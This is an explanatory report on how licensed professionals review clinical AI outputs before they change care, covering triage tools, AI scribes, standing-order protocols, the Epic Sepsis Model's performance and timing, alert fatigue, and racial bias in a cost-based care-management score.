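# Professional review of clinical AI recommendations before they change patient care

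## How a model's advice becomes a change in care

Clinical decision support is software that gives a health professional a prediction, a warning or a recommendation about a patient's care. *MDEF-AI* (Karraz and Shahin, 2026) traces it from the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s, whose logic a clinician could follow step by step, to current machine-learning models, which rely on statistical patterns in past data and are often hard to inspect in that way. Some of this software also counts as a medical device under US law, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out which.

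Hospitals and vendors usually describe these tools as advisory, meaning that the software provides information and a nurse or physician decides what to do. Whether that description is accurate depends on how the output is used. A score that is only displayed has no effect if nobody reads it, but the same score can determine whether a patient waits half an hour or two hours if it is used to order a waiting list. Professional review is whatever a licensed person does between the model's output and the change in care, from glancing at the recommendation and clicking to accept it to fully examining the case.

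### From patient data to an order

In an emergency department, the whole chain can run in minutes. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three American emergency departments in one health system introduced between 2021 and 2023. It supports triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. A model uses information that staff collect from every arriving patient: age, sex, how the patient came in, vital signs, main complaint and active medical problems. It computes three probabilities: one for dying in hospital or entering intensive care, one for emergency surgery and one for admission.

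The tool then compares the probabilities with thresholds, the scores above which it acts, to recommend a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. A high enough probability of critical care or surgery produces a 1 or a 2, and the probability of admission sorts the remaining patients into 3, 4 or 5. Within seconds, the nurse's screen shows the level and a brief note on which facts about the patient raised or lowered it. The nurse accepts the level or assigns another.

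Based on that level, staff see the most urgent patients at once, commonly send levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area, and leave level 3 patients to wait longer. The triage level therefore influences how soon and in which part of the department a physician later writes orders, which are instructions in the patient's record that start care, such as a test, a drug or an admission.

The nurses kept the final say over every patient, but the pattern of care still changed. The share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, level 3 fell from 48.8% to 39.7%, and the median stay dropped from 311 to 292 minutes. Levin and colleagues credit the tool with 15.6 of those 19 minutes after adjusting for other changes. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other factors in the hospitals may explain part of the difference, and the first author works at Danaher Diagnostics. Still, it is reasonable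 evidence that advice can redirect thousands of visits even when staff keep control of every decision.

Reducing three probabilities to a single-digit level discards information. If the threshold for a level is 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% get different levels, though no clinician could tell them apart, while patients at 11% and 40% may get the same one. Generative models, which write text, have no visible threshold, but a similar loss occurs. The screen shows one drug or diagnosis and leaves out the runner-up that the model might have produced on another attempt.

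### A constructed example

The usual measures of such a tool are easiest to understand with invented numbers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition in question.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not ill | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the tool flags. Here it is 80% (40 of 50), so ten ill patients get no alert. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here about 30% (40 of 135). Because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by 19 to 1, about seven in ten alerts are false alarms, even though the tool correctly doesn't flag nine in ten healthy patients.

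Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Suppose a lower threshold catches 47 of the 50 cases but also flags 285 healthy patients. Sensitivity rises to 94%, with only three cases missed, but positive predictive value drops to 47 in 332, or about 14%. Statistics alone can't settle which setting is better, because that depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. Whoever sets the threshold makes that judgment in advance for all 1,000 patients.

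Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the event occurs. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 30% risk of illness, about 30 of them turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it reports twice each patient's true risk, the order stays the same, but a threshold of 20% flags patients whose true risk is 10%.

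Averages can also hide differences in performance between subgroups of patients. Suppose ten of the 50 ill patients are under 40 years old, and the tool flags four of those ten and 36 of the other 40 patients. Overall sensitivity is still 80%, but it is 40% for the younger patients and 90% for the older ones.

### Four ways in which advice acts

**Reordering a queue** changes care without any clinician agreeing to anything. Radiologists traditionally read scans in order of arrival. A triage tool moves suspicious scans to the front, and the FDA has cleared more than 87 such devices, by the count of its own researchers, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*. Their mathematics shows who pays. Take one radiologist who needs 30 minutes per scan on average (S), is busy 80% of the time (ρ = 0.8) and finishes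 the scan in hand before turning to an urgent one. Let ρ₊ be the part of that workload which comes from flagged scans. The average waits are then

flagged: ρS / (1 − ρ₊)

not flagged: ρS / [(1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ)]

For the 1,000 constructed patients in this queue, ρ₊ is 0.8 × 0.135 = 0.108. Without the tool, patients wait 120 minutes on average. With it, flagged patients wait about 27 minutes and the others about 135. The overall average remains 120 because the tool redistributes the waiting without adding reading time. The ten ill patients it missed wait about 15 minutes longer on average than they would have without it.

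Real departments look for many conditions at once, which makes the losses harder to see. Mastrianni and colleagues simulated a queue with one tool for blocked brain arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage, a bleed under the brain's outer covering. Patients with a different bleed, subarachnoid haemorrhage, had no tool of their own and waited significantly longer, although the simulation ranked their condition as more urgent than subdural haemorrhage. No hospital data yet confirm these results for several tools running together, though an earlier version of the model with a single tool agreed with real data. *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020), an older simulation study, found the same weakness in chest X-rays. Films that the software wrongly marks negative move to the end of the list, and their reports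 come dangerously late. The team therefore also examined a method to counteract this effect.

Reordering the list matters more here than the information. Health Imaging reported that when the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center tried a tool for bleeding in the brain, pop-up notices had no effect on waiting times, but reprioritising the list cut the wait from 15.75 to 12.01 minutes per scan.

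**Filling in an order** leaves the clinician one step from action. In February 2026 Epic, a large maker of electronic health records, released a feature that listens to the visit, drafts the note and queues up orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. The clinician then verifies, edits as needed and signs, according to Epic's *AI for Clinicians*. Microsoft's *Manage orders in DAX Copilot for Epic* describes a rival product that suggests orders for drugs, laboratory tests, imaging, procedures and referrals.

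These products mostly transcribe what the clinician has said aloud, so the medical decision comes before the software's draft, but the transcription can be wrong. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists who tried Epic's scribe report that it turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care. It also once drafted the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about past cancer treatment. They caught both errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that clinicians changed orders, such as procedures and laboratory tests, more often than anything else (40.0%, against 27.3% for prescriptions and 7.2% for language style). These edits don't show how many errors clinicians missed and signed. An order that the software failed to queue is even harder to notice, because the list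 on the screen looks complete without it.

**Starting a protocol** relies on a physician's earlier judgment, recorded in a standing order that lets nurses begin specified care for any patient who meets stated conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) allows American hospitals to use standing orders if the medical staff and the heads of nursing and pharmacy have approved them and regularly review them, if the orders follow nationally recognised, evidence-based guidelines, and if a responsible practitioner promptly dates, times and authenticates each use in the patient's record. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, adds in a letter to hospital inspectors that this paperwork should not delay an emergency response. The signature may therefore come after the treatment. State law can be stricter, and insurers may refuse to pay if no physician evaluated the patient, as the American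 Medical Association (AMA) warns.

This arrangement can save time that the patient needs, because the nurse doesn't have to find a physician before acting. But if the stated condition is a model's score, the threshold replaces the physician's order. In the constructed example, nurses would start the protocol on 135 people, 95 of them healthy. None of the four federal conditions mentions the accuracy of a score that triggers the protocol, so a committee would have to think to ask about it.

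A patient who triggers no alert may go unexamined. Suppose a physician reviews all 135 flagged patients in the example, and no one else, without making a mistake. She dismisses the 95 false alarms and confirms the 40 true ones, but she misses the ten ill people the tool did not flag. This kind of review can raise the positive predictive value to 100%, but it cannot raise sensitivity above the tool's own 80%. If she wrongly dismisses two of the 40, sensitivity falls to 76%. Spot checks of the 865 unflagged patients would catch few of the ten. A random sample of 100 would contain about one ill person on average, and roughly three in ten such samples would contain none.

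The tool can leave these ten patients worse off if staff treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. If ward rounds and staff suspicion stay the same, the patients are no worse off, because they would have had no alert without the tool either. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that covers two errors. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt, such as treating one of the 95. An error of omission is overlooking a problem because the machine did not detect it, which is the risk for the ten. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, a legal article, recounts a study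 of omission in which readers of ambiguous mammograms took the computer's lack of prompts as reassurance not to call the patient back.

Karraz and Shahin call this reassurance "AI omission trust" and argue that it differs from automation bias. Their proposal is untested, and the older definition seems to cover much of the same ground. They make a stronger practical point about a common remedy for automation bias, which has clinicians commit to their own judgment before they see the software's advice. Where only an alert triggers that step, it doesn't happen when the software raises no alert. The missed diagnosis then appears in the record as a clinician's oversight, with no mention of the software. Requiring the radiologist to read every film before seeing any result would close the gap, but each film would need a full reading.

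### What a licence adds

In California only a natural person with a licence in good standing may practise medicine, as the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) sets out, and software may not diagnose or treat. The licence gives a physician legal authority to make the decision and places them under a board that can discipline them. It also binds them to a standard of care, which is the skill, knowledge and care that other reasonably careful and prudent physicians ordinarily use in similar circumstances. Nurses have their own licences, with a narrower scope. A physician may use AI as a tool and need not always meet the patient in person, but a prescription requires an appropriate prior examination and a medical reason for the drug.

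A licence settles who may decide and who answers for the decision, but it doesn't make anyone better at spotting a model's mistakes. Nor does a signature show whether the person who signed has judged the case, since someone can approve an output after checking only that it seems acceptable. Independent review requires forming a view of the patient from the underlying information, with a real chance to decide differently from the software.

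In the constructed example, a clinician who approves every alert will be wrong seven times in ten and will soon learn to look harder. A clinician who accepts every absence of an alert will be right 855 times out of 865, which feels like excellent performance, but will miss all ten ill patients in that group. At ten minutes per patient, an independent review of the 135 flagged patients takes 22.5 hours, and a review of all 1,000 takes about 167. A hospital that wants all 1,000 reviewed has to find those hours, and may take them from the care of other patients.

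Permission to disagree with a tool is easy to give, but clinicians can become less willing to use it. At UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, managers assured nurses that they had the final say over a triage tool called KATE AI and would not get into trouble for overriding it, TechTarget reports. In the first weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how sick a patient was, and some 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure. The nurse concluded that the tool must have picked up something she had missed, and an official said the incident won the staff over. The tool may well have been right, but a nurse who remembers that seizure has a reason to defer to it in future, even when it is wrong.

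## Sepsis alerts: a risk score that starts a treatment protocol

Sepsis is a disordered reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs and can kill. Early antibiotics and fluids improve the odds of survival, but no single sign or laboratory value reliably shows who is about to develop sepsis.

Many hospitals therefore use software to monitor all their patients' records. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic supplies with its electronic health record. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

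### From the record to the drip

Epic released the first version of its sepsis prediction model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about the patient a fixed weight and combines them into one number. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues, 2023) reports that Epic set the weights using 405,000 patient encounters at three health care organisations. The facts include age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and drugs, including orders for common antibiotics, which turned out to be very important. The software recalculates the score, which runs from 0 to 100, about every 15 minutes.

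The hospital chooses the threshold. Epic suggested a score between 5 and 8, and the operations committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical centre, chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Two emergency departments in Houston also used 6. Their pop-up alert interrupted physicians and nurses, but it appeared only when somebody opened the chart of a patient whose score had reached the threshold (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*).

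Hospitals differ in how staff must respond to an alert. Staff usually draw blood for a culture, which looks for bacteria, and for a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. They then give antibiotics and intravenous fluids. At the five North Carolina hospitals that Schertz and colleagues studied, a positive sepsis screen did not require staff to do anything. Other hospitals have a protocol that requires staff to act on the alert immediately. American hospitals have a reason to prefer such a protocol because a federal quality measure called SEP-1 encourages them to treat sepsis early. But unnecessary antibiotics and fluids can harm patients who don't have sepsis.

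### The Michigan validation of 2021

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation, a test on patients whose data had not been used to build it. Their retrospective study covered 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

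Their main measure was discrimination, meaning how well the score separates patients who develop sepsis from those who don't. Researchers usually express it as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The Michigan team measured 0.63. *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83. Dutta and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at a threshold of 6, meaning the alerts missed about two of every three patients with sepsis and produced about seven false alarms for each true one.

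Epic disputed the results, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis during the stay, but not when it began. A model tested against such codes can therefore be credited for a high score that comes long after staff have recognized the sepsis.

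### Alerts that follow the clinician

Suppose a physician suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The order raises the patient's risk score, which triggers an alert at 2:15. The alert counts as the model identifying a patient with sepsis, even though it gives the physician no new information.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from cases like this. They gave each of 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine the highest score it had reached by a cutoff time. They then moved the cutoff earlier, first to when the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis, and then to before any sign that clinicians had begun to act, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

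| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity at a threshold of 6 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations. A patient the model flagged before clinicians acted was therefore about as likely to have sepsis as a patient picked at random.

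The last row may slightly understate the model's performance. In almost half of the sepsis cases, the first sign of action was a lactate test, which a physician may order only to rule sepsis out. Yet when the team counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still only 0.55. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and had published on its benefits to patients. That reply is about the alert's effect on patients, which Kamran and colleagues did not test.

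The same delay occurred at other hospitals. Among 1,324 sepsis admissions in North Carolina, the score reached 8 before clinicians ordered antibiotics or blood cultures in only 19.7%. It reached 8 later in 65.5% and never did in the rest. SIRS, a much simpler checklist based on signs such as temperature and heart rate, was positive before those orders in 43.3%, but it also flagged 58% of patients without sepsis, compared with 27% for Epic's model. Four of the five hospitals had a live SIRS alert in their emergency departments, so some clinicians may have acted on it, which would make the checklist look faster than it is.

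In Houston, Ostermayer and colleagues measured a median warning time of zero minutes. Of 7,183 visits with an alert in 2023, sepsis began within six hours of the alert in 7.6%. The figure rises to 31.4% if sepsis at any time in the stay counts, including sepsis that began before the alert. A hospital that is given only the 31.4% figure will expect far more useful warnings than it gets.

### Choosing the threshold

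Schertz and colleagues published the model's error rates at each threshold from 5 to 10. Applied to their 1,663 admissions with sepsis (including sepsis from COVID-19) and 58,844 without, the rates give roughly these counts:

| Threshold | Sepsis patients missed | Patients without sepsis flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 27,700 | 5% |
| 6 | 130 | 22,400 | 6% |
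| 8 | 250 | 15,900 | 8% |
| 10 | 370 | 11,200 | 10% |

The counts overstate the model's performance because they include alerts that came after treatment had started. They still show how many false alarms come with each extra case caught. Lowering the threshold from 10 to 8 catches about 120 more patients with sepsis, with roughly 40 false alarms for each. Lowering it from 6 to 5 catches about 50 more, with roughly 100 false alarms for each.

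Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on what the alert triggers. If a nurse spends a minute checking the chart after each one, 100 false alarms take less than two hours, which seems reasonable for finding one case of sepsis. If each alert starts fluids and antibiotics, 100 people get treatment they don't need. So a threshold that suits a prompt to check the chart is too low for a treatment protocol, and a hospital that attaches a protocol to an existing alert ought to reconsider the threshold. Dutta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Epic's revised model. When they weighed missed cases against false alarms, the model had a net benefit only where a false alarm mattered little.

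Like a triage level, a bare alert leaves out most of the information behind it. It doesn't show how far the score is above the threshold, whether it rose suddenly or over hours, or whether the rise came from falling blood pressure or a colleague's antibiotic order.

A risk score means little outside the hospital that produced it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that Epic's revised model needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia to catch 60% of sepsis cases. The score also isn't a percentage. At Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, a score of 60 didn't mean a 60% risk, and fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis even at very high thresholds.

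### Alert fatigue

When alerts come often and are usually wrong, staff stop responding to them (alert fatigue). *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) reports how often Epic's first model would alert at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Before the pandemic, about 9% of patients triggered an alert on a given day. Three weeks after the first COVID-19 case, the share was 21%, and the hospitals had 43% more alerts from 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported overalerting, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which left a sicker group of patients on the wards, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but they still took up nurses' time when nurses had the least to spare.

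Raising the threshold is one way to reduce false alerts. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an older emergency-department alert whose designers had seen an earlier tool fail because false positives led clinicians to disengage. They set the newer alert's threshold to avoid alert fatigue and reached a sensitivity of 76%, short of their 80% target.

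Another remedy is to mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour mute would have cut alerts substantially, though it couldn't make the remaining ones more accurate. Muting may even make them less useful. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that it reduced the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53 in a preprint on three hospitals near Boston, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. This is probably because many patients who later develop sepsis set off a false alarm early in their stay, and the mute then covers the hours when a warning would have helped.

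### When a nurse doubts the alert

A false alarm is harder to deal with when the person who receives it isn't free to dismiss it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a nurse in that position. Adam Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis. Under the protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to put the patient in a room at once, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

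Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid. A hospital spokesperson said they couldn't comment on a specific case, but that the hospital views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgment of its care teams.

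This is one nurse's account, and it doesn't establish whether the woman had sepsis. The alert may well have been right. But a sepsis score estimates only the risk of sepsis, not whether a particular patient can tolerate a large amount of fluid, so a more accurate model could have led to the same instruction. The protocol called for the fluids, so only an exception written into it or the person at the bedside could protect a dialysis patient. The physician's review settled the matter, but it happened only because the physician was within earshot.

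Other complaints are about time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, yet hospital policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. That takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors the systems. Mitchell's estimate covers more than sepsis alerts, and a false-alarm rate of one half would be far better than any sepsis figure above. He objects to having to respond to every alert. Nurses in California and New York City have also held demonstrations to draw attention to unregulated algorithmic tools in health care.

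Hospitals sometimes agree with staff who doubt an alert system. UC Davis Health piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked vital signs and sent alerts to nurses, who found them vague. It dropped the device after about a year because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

### Epic's revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on data from its own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations were still using the first version. The older results are therefore out of date for only some hospitals.

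The new version is clearly better. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same 227,091 encounters at four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 with the new version, against 0.65 to 0.84 with the old one. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, against 7% to 14% with the old version. A nurse would still see three to seven false alarms for each true one, and four in ten cases would have to be found some other way.

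Much of the timing problem is also gone. The AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when counting only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and correct alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the site. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran the new version as a silent trial on 198,494 encounters, so alerts could not influence clinicians. The AUROC held up when they counted only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

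A warning that comes before the order may still be late by clinicians' standards. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read about eight real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition Epic used to train the new version. The median correct alert at Mass General Brigham came 3.4 hours before that point. Deciding is easier from a written summary than on a busy ward, but the gap suggests that developers have trained their models to predict a point after the one that matters for treatment.

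As the four-system study applied Sepsis-3, a patient has a suspected infection only if clinicians both ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. The accuracy figures therefore count someone whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated as a patient without it. An alert could do the most good for these patients.

The four-system study also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no complete blood count, because Epic advises against relying on early scores until one is available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, with the highest share at Michigan. If they count as missed, the 60% sensitivity there falls to about 42%. Many were probably ill enough on arrival for clinicians to act without a score, but a nurse who knows that the software is monitoring a patient may not know that it has no usable score yet.

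Performance also varies by patient group and hospital, which the averages don't show. At Mass General Brigham, about two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and the model can easily rank such patients below someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. In the four-system study, the model performed worst at the two large referral hospitals, whose patients are more complex. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version similarly did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients.

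Tuttle and colleagues ran the new version silently, without local retraining, at a threshold of 25, and found that its results varied more by age than by race or sex. It caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, though the second figure is imprecise because the younger group had just 54 cases. At the same threshold, the model also flagged about a third of the patients over 69 who never developed sepsis.

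These researchers also found six false alerts for each true one when they counted by patient, but 24 when they checked each hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse on a shift would see.

### Do patients do better?

Better prediction helps patients only if it leads to earlier or more appropriate treatment, and there is little evidence that it does. Dutta and colleagues know of one study in which outcomes may have improved with Epic's model. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after a hospital introduced the alert than before. However, they identified cases from billing codes. If the campaign around a new alert leads staff to diagnose milder sepsis, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if no lives are saved.

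The AMA describes another sepsis alert. Patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours than when they dismissed it, confirmed it later or never responded, after adjustment for how the patients presented and how ill they were. The AMA attributes this to trust in the tool, but clinicians probably confirm fastest when sepsis is obvious, and they would have treated many of those patients quickly without an alert.

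Only random assignment, with the alert shown for some patients and hidden for others, deals with both problems. The few such trials have had mixed results. The 2021 alert count by Wong and colleagues notes that early warning systems had not reliably improved patients' outcomes, citing a randomised evaluation of an alert for severe sepsis. The 2026 validation cites a more encouraging trial by Tarabichi and colleagues, which sent the warning to a pharmacist as well as the treating clinician, aiming to speed up antibiotics in an emergency department. Any gain is due to the alert and the pharmacist together, so a hospital that installs only the software can't count on it.

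## The care-management score that passed over sicker Black patients

Besides sepsis alerts, which concern the next few hours, American health systems use predictions to decide who gets extra help over the coming year. Their high-risk care management programmes give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, more primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

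*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, October 2019) showed that when one of these tools gave Black and White patients the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. The paper doesn't name the product. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019), New York regulators identified it as Impact Pro, which the UnitedHealth Group subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals.

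### Who got into the programme

The team studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The software used a year of each patient's insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to produce a risk score for the following year.

The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care physician, who received information from their records and a prompt to consider whether the programme would help them. Scores below the 55th percentile did not trigger a review.

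At the upper threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Health measurements showed the same pattern, so differences in how doctors record diagnoses can't fully explain the gap. At the same score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier research, the paper estimates that the blood pressure difference implies a 7.6% higher death rate and the HbA1c difference a 30% higher one.

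To see how this affected enrolment, the researchers simulated a programme without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relies on patients' later illnesses, which can't be known in advance, so it is a better measure of the gap than of what a repaired model would achieve.

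### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

The hospital wanted to find patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much their care would cost. It predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care in the following year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

Spending depends on the care people receive as well as the care they need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had lower costs for specialists and planned surgical stays, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust between patients and doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black physician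 accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White physician. So a model that predicts cost accurately will underestimate the needs of anyone who has trouble getting care. In his testimony to a US Senate committee, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) extends this point to poorer, rural and less-educated patients.

Cost was a defensible target. Insurance data contain no variable for future health needs, sick people do generate costs, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the ten most widely used tools by how well they predicted cost. But other targets were available, and the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data to compare targets. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

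| Target the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A model that predicted illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those flagged for the programme. It also identified more illness overall, but forecast spending less accurately. A hospital concerned mainly with its budget might prefer the cost model, but if so, it should describe the programme as cost control.

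### What the doctors changed

UnitedHealth defended the score as "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients and said the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the individual, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. If that defence is right, physicians who receive the score should correct at least some of its errors. Obermeyer and colleagues could test this because they knew which patients the hospital had enrolled. They compared those patients with the ones chosen by four simulated methods of filling the same number of places.

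| How the places are filled | Black patients enrolled | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Sickest (predicted) among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Sickest (predicted) of all patients | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment included only 0.9 percentage points more Black patients than a random draw that kept the number of places at each score the same. The reported P value of 0.83 means that chance could easily have produced this difference, though the standard errors in the same table suggest that chance is a less likely explanation. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have added 8.6 points, almost ten times as much. The enrolled patients also accounted for no more of the chronic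 illness than the randomly drawn patients did.

This is one of the few direct measurements of what professional review did to a biased score, but it isn't a clean test of medical judgment. Enrolment also depended on the patient's clinic, on continuous insurance and on not living in a nursing home. Automatic identification didn't guarantee enrolment, since 3% of scores were above the upper threshold but the hospital enrolled patients in only 1.3% of cases. Some doctors may have picked the patients they expected to benefit most, which a count of illnesses doesn't measure.

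Even so, doctors could easily miss the bias, because a physician sees one patient and one score at a time, and a low score looks reasonable for somebody who rarely comes to the clinic. The pattern appears only when someone compares Black and White patients with equal scores across the whole hospital. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a later article, suggests that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. There were also many prompts for the number of places in the program. About 42% of scores fell between the two thresholds, so a doctor who wanted to find the sickest patients had a long list to search. Sick patients who scored below the 55th percentile were not on that list, so even a careful review of it could not help them.

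### The response to the study

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated the work on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new prediction target that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The researchers continued the collaboration without pay.

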